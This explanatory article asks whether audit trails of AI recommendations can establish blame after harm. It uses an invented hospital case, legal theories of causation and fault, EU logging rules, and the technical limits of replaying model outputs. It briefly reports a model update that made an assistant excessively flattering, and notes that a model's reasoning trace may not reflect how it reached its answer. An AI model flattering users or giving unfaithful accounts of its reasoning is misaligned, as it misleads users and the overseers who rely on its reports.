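# Can audit trails of AI recommendations support assigning blame after harm?

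## What has to be shown before anyone can be blamed?

Hospitals, banks, insurers and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend actions, such as which patient to call back, which insurance claim to question or which applicant to interview. Many of them also keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the AI system received and produced, how its operators had set it up, and who approved or acted on its output. The stored entries are called the log. If someone follows a recommendation and harm results, investigators and courts use the log to find out what went wrong and whether anybody is at fault. What they can learn from it depends partly on the quality of the record and partly on what a finding of fault requires. Lawyers and philosophers worked out most of those requirements before AI systems existed.

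### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. A patient has a chest scan, and the radiologist's report lists, among other findings, a 9 mm nodule (a small rounded spot) in one lung. The hospital's protocol for a nodule of that size is a repeat scan after three months. The patient's doctor uses a tool that drafts follow-up plans from such reports, which a software vendor built on another company's language model. Three weeks before the patient's visit, the vendor changed the tool's prompt template. For this patient, the tool writes that no follow-up is needed, and the doctor accepts the draft after 11 seconds. Fourteen months later, the patient has lung cancer.

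A language model is a program that continues text. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. The software then picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. This is called sampling. A setting called the temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each pick by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose that, where the draft turns to follow-up, the model gives the correct "repeat scan" a probability of 0.9 and the incorrect "none" a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, one draft in ten is wrong. At 0.5 it is about one in 82, and at 2 it is one in four. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the most likely piece. A doctor can therefore receive a bad draft that most other runs on the same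 scan report would not have produced.

The vendor's software always inserts the scan report into a prompt template, a fixed text with instructions such as "list only findings that need action", and sends the combined text to the model. The software uses the same template for every patient, and doctors do not normally see it. The model version identifies the set of trained numbers that the model company was running on the day. The company may replace that set while the product keeps its name. Regulators in the European Union and elsewhere distinguish the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The vendor is the provider of the drafting tool, the model company is the provider of the underlying model, and the hospital is the deployer.

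### Cause, blame and liability

A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every care but runs over a child. The driver caused the death but is not at fault, although he would do wrong to shrug it off. People can also be legally liable without being morally to blame. In tort law, under which victims sue those who injured them, negligence means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), being incapable of meeting that standard is no defence, so an exhausted junior doctor might be legally negligent but morally excused. A doctor who accepts drafts unread, but whose patients all happen to be healthy, is careless but not to blame for any harm.

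Blame, then, is a judgement that a person or organisation is at fault for a harm. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, took her account of it from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom it has two parts, causation and a faulty action. In practice the two parts unfold into five requirements:

- there was a harm;
- the conduct was a but-for cause of it, meaning that without the conduct the harm would not have happened;
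- the conduct breached a duty or a standard of care;
- the person had the power to act otherwise;
- the person knew of the danger, or had reason to know.

The but-for test is awkward to apply because it concerns something that did not happen. In the hospital case, the harm is a delay of about eleven months and any effects it had on the patient, not the cancer itself, which the draft did not cause. To show that the draft caused this harm, the patient's lawyers must show that a repeat scan at three months would have revealed the disease, that the doctor would have ordered the scan if the draft had recommended it, and that treatment at that point would have gone better. The log is relevant only to the second of these. The other two depend on medical evidence, which usually yields a probability.

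The but-for test also does not single out one person. Without the new template there might have been no bad draft, and without the doctor's click the bad draft would have had no effect, so both can be but-for causes of the same delay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts commonly hold each person fully liable when several people's acts are each necessary to a harm. The vendor might answer that the doctor's later decision broke the chain of causation, but that defence normally requires the later person to have acted with great culpability, usually on purpose and sometimes recklessly. Accepting a draft too quickly looks like ordinary carelessness, which is not enough.

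Two complications matter when reading a log. First, the faulty aspect of the conduct may have made no difference. A doctor who accepted the draft in eleven seconds might also have accepted it after five minutes if the screen showed only the draft and not the radiologist's report. Courts have occasionally, and inconsistently, refused liability on this ground. Second, two failures can each be sufficient to cause the harm. Suppose the hospital had neglected a fault that stopped every order from that clinic from reaching the scanning department. Then neither the doctor's failure to order a scan nor the hospital's failure to repair the link passes the but-for test, since correcting either one alone would still have left the patient unscanned. When the two causes are positive acts, courts set the test aside and hold both culpable parties liable, but when they are failures to act, courts mostly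 hold neither liable.

The remaining requirements concern the person more than the chain of events. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), by the trial attorney Rick Wagner, argues that ordinary negligence law (duty, breach, foreseeability, causation and damages) already covers advice from AI systems. Under the Colorado decisions he cites, an injury can be foreseeable without the defendant being able to predict its exact mechanism. It is enough that a careful vendor would have expected some edits to drop important findings, even if it could not have foreseen that this edit would drop lung nodules.

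Strict liability removes most of this. In the standard comparison, a driver has a duty not to injure people by driving carelessly, while someone blasting with dynamite has a duty not to injure people by blasting, however careful he is. Harm and causation must still be shown, but not a breached standard of care, so there is no inquiry into what the defendant knew or could have done differently. Under such a rule, the 11 seconds would matter much less, but it would matter just as much whether the new template produced the bad draft.

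Whether courts should apply strict liability to AI is disputed. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a study of corporate liability, Petrin (2026) grants that strict liability would ease the victim's burden of proof, but finds a general rule hard to justify because AI systems differ so much in how dangerous they are. He allows that narrow rules for particular uses may be appropriate. He also notes that even under strict product liability, courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether a product was defective.

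### Who could be at fault in the hospital case

| Candidate | Conduct in question | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Accepted the draft after 11 seconds | The scan report was within reach, a competent doctor would have checked it, and the check would have led to a repeat scan |
| Hospital | Chose the tool, set the workload and the rules for review | It knew or should have known that drafts omitted findings, or that doctors had no time to check them, and a workable safeguard would have caught this one |
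| Vendor | Changed the prompt template three weeks earlier | The old template would have produced a correct draft, and a careful vendor would have run tests that revealed the problem |
| Model company | Trained, released and perhaps updated the model | The model had a flaw that the company knew or should have known about, and it neither fixed the flaw nor warned the vendor |

The language model is not a candidate for blame. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but has no intentions. Courts have so far taken a similar approach. In the cases Petrin reviews, judges looked at how an organisation designed, controlled and used the system, not at whether the AI's output was itself wrongful.

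The doctor is the most visible party, and probably easier to blame than the evidence warrants. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who observed that people favour free and deliberate human acts over natural events as "the" cause. It also cites Lagnado and Channon's later finding that people rate intentional and foreseeable acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintended acts or physical events. Studies comparing a human with an AI system have had mixed results, with participants assigning the AI more responsibility in some and about the same or less in others. Still, a log that ends with a named doctor's click records the kind of act that people tend to pick as the cause.

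The case against the hospital depends on whether the tool assisted the doctor's judgement or replaced it. Wagner's example is Colossus, a program with fixed rules that insurers used from the late 1990s to value injury claims. Insurers described it as advisory, but litigants and regulators examined whether claims staff had any real discretion to depart from its figures, and treated the program as part of the insurer's own conduct. If the hospital scheduled its doctors so tightly that 11 seconds was normal, the same reasoning would move much of the fault from the doctor to the hospital.

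Fewer cases involve the two companies. Petrin describes a US decision involving Workday, which sells hiring software. The decision indicates that a vendor can face liability to outsiders when its customers hand a core function to its tool, though it rested on anti-discrimination statutes. In another case, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI over allegedly defamatory statements by ChatGPT. Courts have been unwilling to impose strict liability on a developer merely for releasing a system known to make mistakes, and have looked instead at its warnings and the care it took. A bad draft alone would therefore not put the model company at fault.

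### Three questions to put to a log

The table needs facts of several kinds, and investigators can go wrong by taking an answer to one question for an answer to another.

To establish what happened, an investigator has to reconstruct the event from stored records of the text sent to the model, the draft it returned, the time on the screen and the click. Even this can fail if the records are incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that hands a task to a second agent, which then uses another company's software to fetch sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's request but no trace that the first agent started the process. The hospital equivalent would be a log that contains the doctor's name and the draft but doesn't show that the vendor had changed the template. That change would be recorded in the vendor's files, if anywhere.

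Investigators can try to replay the decision by running the system again under the recorded conditions to see whether it gives the same output, or by changing one condition to see what difference that makes. Because sampling can vary the output, a single run is weak evidence. If the old template gave a wrong draft twice in a hundred runs and the new one forty times, the case against the vendor would be much stronger than if both gave it twice. Comparing repeated runs is the closest anyone can come to testing whether the new template was a but-for cause of the wrong draft, but it doesn't show what the doctor would have done with a better draft.

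Investigators' "why" questions are of two kinds. The question of why the model produced "no follow-up" is about a mechanism. The questions of why the vendor changed the template and why the doctor did not open the report are about reasons, which bear on fault in a way that a mechanism does not. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues for records that cover both, so that investigators can establish how a system worked, how it came to be built and for what purpose. A log of inputs and outputs will rarely contain anybody's reasons, so investigators will usually have to look for them in emails, change requests, test reports and testimony.

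### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Some philosophers doubt that better records would help, because they think that for some harms by AI systems there is nobody to blame. Matthias (2004) makes the classic argument for this view in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, this makes it clear who is responsible. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. With a machine that learns, however, the designer does not write the behaviour line by line and can only learn about it through tests, not by reading the trained network. If the machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings the designer never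 saw. The operator cannot predict the machine's behaviour either. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly held responsible, and that the gap will widen because society will not give them up.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that learned to find lung cancer in microscope images, intended for places without a senior pathologist. Its makers designed it to hardly ever miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias argues that when it diagnoses a healthy person with cancer, the programmer cannot justly be held responsible, because the programmer made the best choice available and the limitation was known beforehand.

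The hospital case fits his argument less well. The doctor was there and had the training to check the draft. The model, as such products usually work, did not learn from the hospital's patients between versions. The most suspicious event is an edit that a person made on a known date. His point about opacity still applies, because nobody at the vendor could have worked out from the model's internal numbers what the new wording would do. But the vendor could have tried the wording on a few hundred old scan reports, and failing to run an obvious test is an ordinary kind of fault.

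Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands" is a different difficulty, in which somebody may well be at fault but so many people contributed that it is hard to tell who. She argued that the most visible causes of a mishap are often far from where the decisions were made. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to machine learning, where a company may build on a model that many people elsewhere helped make. It also updates another of her barriers to accountability, the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable, with the example of a skin-cancer detector whose expected accuracy is 94%. As long as the detector performs at that level, its developers can call any single miss expected, and no one answers for it. The hospital's vendor could say the same of one bad draft. That reply would be weak if the error rate had jumped three weeks earlier,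 but only records covering many patients could show that.

Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. Several writers go further and deny that the gap is a real absence of responsibility. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that a harm by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the single notion with two, the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and a faulty distribution of control. Kiener thinks there is too much responsibility, because anyone who caused a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, at fault or not, and with an AI system that may be dozens of people. Petrin, a legal scholar, thinks true gaps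 are possible but probably rare, because harm usually results from some failure in design, testing, warning, deployment or supervision.

These replies suggest that many apparent gaps come from missing records and unassigned duties, which need different remedies. If the vendor kept no copy of the old template, evidence is missing that an audit trail would have preserved. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified auditing of systems made up of many AI agents, starts from this problem and aims to produce the evidence that judgements of culpability require. But if the contract gave neither the vendor nor the hospital the job of testing the tool after a change, a perfect log would show that no one tested it without showing whose job it was. An investigator would then have to argue, from what each knew and was able to do, that one of them should have taken it on.

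Neither remedy works in a small number of cases. In the cases Petrin describes, everyone behind the system took reasonable care and an unforeseeable harm occurred anyway. He also includes offences that require intent or knowledge that no person or company had. Even where no one seems responsible, Gong (2025) would assign responsibility to those who voluntarily gave up control and expected to benefit from doing so. In the hospital case, that might mean the hospital or the vendor. This proposal addresses who should bear the loss, but it does not show that they did anything wrong. If the log and the companies' files showed that all four candidates had been careful, the right finding would be that nobody was to blame for the delay, and the patient would have to seek compensation through strict liability or insurance.

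## What do AI audit trails record, and who has to keep them?

Investigators can clear or blame the four candidates in the hospital case only on facts that somebody recorded at the time or can still testify to. An audit trail can record individual decisions, such as the text that went into the model and what the doctor did with the result. It can also record the history of the system, such as who changed the prompt template and who approved the change. A recorded fact that settles one requirement of blame may be useless for another.

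### The record of one decision

The full input is everything the model received for this patient, and it bears on but-for causation. Suppose the software that transfers scan reports cuts off long ones, so the line about the nodule never reached the model. Then the model could not have recommended a repeat scan, and the fault lies with whoever built or maintained the transfer. If the line did arrive, the template and the model need examining next. Many tools also retrieve documents, such as the hospital's follow-up protocol, and add them to the input. These documents may be revised later, so a log that records only a document's name can mislead. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of security incidents should contain, recommends storing a version number for outside data, or the full data where no version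 number exists.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer adds to every request, much as the vendor does with its template. Its text and version help show whether the vendor's edit caused the bad draft, and together with the date they help show whether the vendor was careless. One edit can change a system's behaviour everywhere at once. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). A log will often contain only a label, such as "template 14", which is no use unless the vendor has kept the text of templates 13 and 14.

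Investigators can use the exact model version to assess the case against the model company and what anyone knew at the time. They can group incidents that involve the same version and look up which defects the company had heard of by then. But knowing that a version changed doesn't explain what went wrong with it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem.

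The temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random number generator, so the same seed gives the same draws) matter mainly for replaying the draft, which helps test but-for causation. The temperature is also relevant to whether the vendor took enough care. A high setting makes wrong drafts like this one more common, so a vendor that had chosen a temperature of 2 for medical use would have to explain why.

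Software often alters a model's output before it reaches the screen, so a complete log contains both the original output and the version displayed. If the model's last line was "repeat scan in three months" and the vendor's formatting code dropped it, the code caused the omission. For this kind of reason, Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for every component around the model, including the filters that check its output.

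A confidence score is meant to estimate how likely an output is to be right. Scores and any alternative drafts can help show what the doctor and the vendor knew. Suppose the software gave this draft a low score. If the doctor's screen displayed the score, the doctor had a reason to open the scan report. If the software only stored the score, the vendor had a warning that the doctor never saw. Investigators can't tell which happened unless the log also records what was on the screen.

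A tool call is a request from the model to other software, for instance to look up earlier scans. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that normally consults a customer's order history but gives generic advice when a request limit blocks the lookup. From the final answer alone, this looks like poor work by the model. With a record of the failed call, an investigator can trace the problem to whoever set the limit. Pustozerova and colleagues would also record which tools the system could have used and under whose permissions each call ran. Those entries can help show whether someone breached a duty of care, because giving a system more access than its job requires can be careless.

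The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out its answer, may include a remark that the instructions ask only for findings that need action. That would suggest the template was the cause. Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the process that produced the output, so investigators should treat it as a lead to test.

The log should also show whether the doctor accepted, edited or rejected the draft, how long the doctor took, and which documents the doctor opened before deciding. For one patient, this is evidence of whether the doctor met the standard of care. A year of these records is also evidence about the hospital. If most of its doctors accepted most drafts within 15 seconds, the hospital had reason to know that review had become a formality.

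### The history of the system

A log of single decisions starts only once the tool is running, but Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a trail that starts much earlier. A company that trains its own model would begin with the sources and licences of its training data. A company that builds on someone else's model, like the hospital's vendor, would begin with its choice of that model. The trail would then record how the company adapted the model, what tests it ran, who released the result and for what use, which settings went live on which date, and how staff dealt with complaints. Every entry includes a time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and codes for the model, the dataset and the deployment. An investigator can use the codes to find everything recorded about one deployment between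 two dates.

The proposal gives human decisions their own entries. An approval is permission for a step such as wider use of a tool, a waiver is permission to set aside a normal control under stated conditions, and an attestation is a formal declaration, for example that testing is complete. Each entry records who made the decision, the reason, any conditions and the supporting documents.

These entries help show who could have acted differently and what they knew, which records of inputs and outputs hardly do. An approval of the new template would identify someone at the vendor who could have stopped it, and the attached test reports would show what information was available to that person. A waiver could be more damaging, because anyone who waives a test knows that the company normally requires it. But a waiver with a good reason and an end date might count in the vendor's favour. The stated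 reason is only what someone chose to write down, and emails from the same week may give a different one.

Ojewale and colleagues work through two scenarios, one of which is close to the hospital case. In it, an imagined tool called NoteAssist drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans, and some months after its launch a safety office notices that follow-up of abnormal findings has been late. With a full trail, the reviewers could find out when prompts changed, whether checks for mandatory sections were on, and when anyone last measured how complete the notes were. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the trail would show the order of events but not that one caused another, and that someone would still have to review patients' charts. They built a small open-source program to show that the idea is feasible, but leave to future studies how auditors and regulators would use such trails.

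Ezell and colleagues start from the other end, with an incident that someone has to explain. They wrote about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on other software, but most of their scheme fits the drafting tool. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

- system factors, which lie in how developers built the system, including its training data, system prompt and surrounding code;
- contextual factors, which belong to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or misleading information;
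- cognitive errors, which are visible failures in what the system did with its input, such as overlooking or misunderstanding part of it.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain and arise from system and contextual factors. In the hospital case, the failure to carry the nodule into the plan would be a cognitive error, and the new template would be a system factor. These labels don't settle who is at fault. The template would also be a contextual factor because it defines the task. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps because they sort causes to find remedies.

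To test such explanations, they want investigators to have activity logs of every component's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system (with change logs and, in serious cases, access to the system itself), and information about the tools it used. In their scheme, change logs help only with system factors, and records of user prompts and tools help only with contextual ones. Outputs and timestamps help with all kinds of cause. A hospital with perfect activity logs but without the vendor's change log could describe the model's mistake in detail but not connect it to the edit. The scheme also leaves out the doctor, because its cognitive errors and contextual factors concern only the machine and its surroundings. Investigators who want to assign blame also have to consider the conduct of the person who accepted the output.

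### What the hospital's log holds and lacks

Suppose the hospital's log is an ordinary one, kept to show who signed which note.

| Field | In the hospital's log? | Who else might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan report sent to the tool | Yes | Vendor |
| Documents the tool retrieved | No | Vendor |
| Prompt template and its version | No | Vendor |
| Model version | No, only the product's name | Vendor, model company |
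| Temperature and seed | No | Vendor, model company |
| Draft shown to the doctor | Yes | Vendor |
| Scores and alternative drafts | No | Vendor, if its software asked for them |
| Tool calls | No | Vendor |
| Reasoning trace | No | Vendor or model company, if either stored it |
| Doctor's action | Name, click and 11 seconds, but not whether the doctor opened the scan report | The patient-record system, if it logs who opens what |
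| Approval of the template change | No | Vendor |
| Approval of the tool and its rules for review | No | Hospital committee papers |

The hospital can show what the doctor did far better than it can show what either company did, because the companies run the software and the hospital sees only what appears on its screens. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the organisation operating an AI system can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, though it may choose, for privacy reasons, not to store them. A patient's lawyer who starts with the hospital's log will therefore find the evidence against the doctor first.

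### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes do not include helping an injured person prove a claim. An investigator could argue that the vendor's template edit belongs in the log as a possible substantial modification, but the article does not mention prompts, model versions or settings. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* likewise finds no specific guidance in the Act on which data to record.

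Only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing, say, their faces with a database, does Article 12 list minimum contents. The log must show:

- when each use started and ended;
- which reference database the system checked;
- the input data that led to a match;
- who verified the result.

The last item is included because the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This list would help someone the system had wrongly identified more than someone harmed by a missed match, because the minimum log includes input data only when the search found a match. The hospital's failure is also an omission, so even this list would not guarantee that its scan report survived.

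Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the vendor hosts the tool, most of the useful entries are under the vendor's control, so the hospital's duty covers little. The model company, which supplies a component, does not have to keep anything under these articles unless it is also the provider of the high-risk system.

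Six months is short for medicine. The patient's cancer was found 14 months after the visit, so both parties could have met the minimum and deleted their logs eight months before that. They would have to argue that six months was "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a tool that plans scans months ahead. That argument is hard to defend, but the Act gives no figure for such a case. Pustozerova and colleagues raise a similar worry about attackers who corrupt an agent gradually, because the six months may run out before anyone notices.

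None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards. Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

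The drafting tool may not count as high-risk, because Annex III includes emergency triage of patients but not follow-up planning. It could still qualify under product safety law, since the National Law Review names medical devices among the products that the 2028 date concerns. A vendor that sells its tool as a documentation aid will say that it is not a medical device. Even if it is one, the Commission may limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, and must specify any such limits by 2 August 2027. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this power covers the provider's logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the deployer would still have to keep whatever logs the system generated.

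Annex IV of the Act may matter more to the case against the vendor. It lists the technical documentation that a provider of a high-risk system must draw up, including relevant changes made over the system's life and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years, so an investigator could check whether the vendor had tested a change, and who had signed the test report, even after the log of the patient's visit was gone. A small edit to a template might still go unrecorded if the vendor had not considered it relevant.

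### Guidance and standards

For now, organisations deciding what to log must rely on guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide that suggests logging the user's identity, the input data and their source, the outputs, and the model with its version and configuration. That covers much of what the hospital's log lacks. But its example log for an AI system that delivers insulin omits the model version, though it lists doses, blood glucose, alerts and prescription changes. A company that copied the example could show that a patient had received too much insulin but might be unable to show which version of the software had chosen the dose.

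Two standards should eventually fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had only gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the European standard's planned publication date, which would leave companies about six months before the first of the Act's new deadlines.

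### Rules that ask for more

Financial regulators have dealt with a version of this problem for years. Under EU rules that have applied since January 2018 (Delegated Regulation 2017/590), an investment firm that reports a transaction must give a code for the person or algorithm in the firm that made the investment decision and a code for the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. If a person and an algorithm both helped carry out the trade, the firm must say which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. A companion regulation, 2017/589, requires firms that trade by algorithm to record what each material change to their software was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. Firms must keep their order and transaction data for five years.

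If the rule on software changes applied to the drafting tool, investigators would learn who edited the template and who approved the edit, which is most of what they need to start investigating the vendor. The rule on codes would help less. The hospital could satisfy it by naming the doctor as "primarily responsible" for every draft, and it would have made that decision before any patient was harmed and without considering whether its doctors had time to read the drafts. Such a code shows who to question first, but it isn't evidence of fault.

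California has two narrower rules. Civil Rights Council regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. This includes the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to develop or customise it for that employer. An applicant who suspects discrimination two years after a rejection might therefore still be able to find the inputs and scores. The regulations do not explicitly mention prompt templates or sampling settings, so an employer could dispute whether those count as data.

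The other rule, Senate Bill 524 (2025), covers police reports that officers write with AI. A police agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio recordings went into the report. A defence lawyer can compare the draft with the final text to see what the officer corrected and what the officer left unchanged. The hospital's log allows the same comparison because it contains both the draft and the accepted plan. The rule does not require agencies to keep the instructions used to generate the draft, so if the software left out a witness, the lawyer could see the omission but not what caused it.

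Together, these rules would preserve much of what the investigators in the hospital case need, but each covers only its own sector. The investigators would have to hope that the drafting tool's vendor had chosen to keep its old templates.

### What fuller logs would cost

For a tool that handles only text, storage is cheap. If the hospital produces 1,000 drafts a day and each needs 20 kilobytes for the scan report, draft, settings and user actions, the records take up about 7 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. The vendor needs to store each template only once, with its version number in every entry. Agents that work through many steps produce far more data. Ojewale and colleagues expect continuous use and monitoring of a large system to generate millions of records, too many to read without software that summarises them and picks out anomalies.

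Sources disagree about how much text to keep. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, and longer if an investigation requires it or the use is risky. Ojewale and colleagues are more concerned about privacy and prefer descriptive data to raw text. Their program stores a hash of each request and response, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from it. Hashes alone would not be enough for the hospital, because investigators could not read the draft or replay the request. But the patient's record already contains the scan report, so the log could refer to it instead of storing a second copy of sensitive data.

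Model companies may keep their copies only briefly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected violations of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A vendor that handles patient data has good reason to sign such an agreement, but it would then have to keep its own logs.

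Staff time is harder to estimate. Ojewale and colleagues expect modest effort because their program attaches to existing software with a few lines of code, but they infer this from the design, not from measurements. Staff at each organisation must also agree on shared codes, so that the hospital's entry for a draft can be matched to the vendor's entry for a template, and someone must write the reasons for approvals. If an engineer edits a template five times a week and spends ten minutes explaining each edit, the explanations take 50 minutes a week. The greater danger is that people who must explain every small edit start typing the same phrase each time. An entry that reads "improved wording" would not help anyone find out whether the vendor had tested the change.

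## Can a logged recommendation be run again?

The patient's lawyers could ask the vendor to run the same scan report through the same tool again. If the tool now recommends a repeat scan, that would not prove that the log is wrong, as the vendor might argue, or that the vendor has quietly repaired a fault, as the lawyers might argue. The same request can produce different text for several unrelated reasons. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, notes that an auditor who replays a decision and gets a different answer cannot tell whether sampling, a new model version or a changed input caused the difference.

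### Where a replay can diverge

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the sources of variation by the layer of the system where each one enters. They wrote about AI agents, but the same layers apply to the drafting tool.

| Layer | What can change | What the log must hold for a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draws that pick each piece of text | Seed, temperature and other sampling settings, version of the sampling code |
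| Serving | Rounding in the arithmetic, the model version, the route a request takes | Exact model version, serving software and its settings, type and number of processors |
| Input | Prompt template, retrieved documents, saved memory | The complete text sent to the model |
| Control software | Retries, timeouts, defaults, rules for reading the model's answer | Every attempt, including failed ones, and the version of the software |
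| Tools | Databases, web pages, other programs | The arguments and the result of each call |

Hydari and Iqbal add the organisation's process as an outermost layer. A random seed does not control that layer, so running the tool again cannot reproduce the doctor's 11 seconds.

Sampling is the easiest layer to hold fixed. With the logged seed, the software repeats the original random draws. Those draws pick the same tokens (the pieces of text that the model chooses one at a time) as long as the model computes exactly the same probabilities, which it often doesn't.

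### Rounding and other people's requests

Setting the temperature to zero should remove chance, but in practice the answers still vary. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

To use its processors efficiently, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and computes them together. Much of this work is adding long lists of numbers, and the size of the batch partly determines how the software divides each list among the processor's cores. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A different batch size can therefore change the order of addition and alter the last digits of the model's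 scores. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, this can swap their order, and because the model computes every later token from the text so far, one swap can change the rest of the answer.

The same request can produce different outputs because the other traffic on the server varies. Many engineers had blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor and got identical results. To replay a draft exactly on a shared server, investigators would have to know which other customers' requests were in its batch, which a hospital cannot see and a vendor usually cannot either.

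The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". This difference is harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but the same mechanism can also change more important words.

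Rounding matters more when a model's leading options have similar scores. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models 50 times in each of many configurations. Rounding hardly moved probabilities near 0 or 1 but noticeably moved those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested a small model on 32,640 token choices. Changing the batch size altered 62 of them, all among the 4% where the two leading scores were nearly equal.

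*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a near-tie. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Models that write long reasoning traces encounter more near-ties. Across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, one reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, even at temperature zero. Computing with more digits (32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit) removed nearly all of the variation, but it takes more memory and time.

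### A worked example

Suppose that with the vendor's new template, the decisive words of the draft had a probability of 0.520 for "no follow-up" and 0.480 for "refer", meaning a referral for the repeat scan. A simple way to sample is to draw a number between 0 and 1, write "no follow-up" if it is below 0.520, and write "refer" otherwise. The logged seed gives 0.515, so the tool writes "no follow-up".

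During the replay the server is busier, and rounding shifts the probability of "no follow-up" to 0.513. The seed still gives 0.515, which is now above the boundary. The tool therefore writes "refer", the opposite of its original advice, even though every entry in the log is correct.

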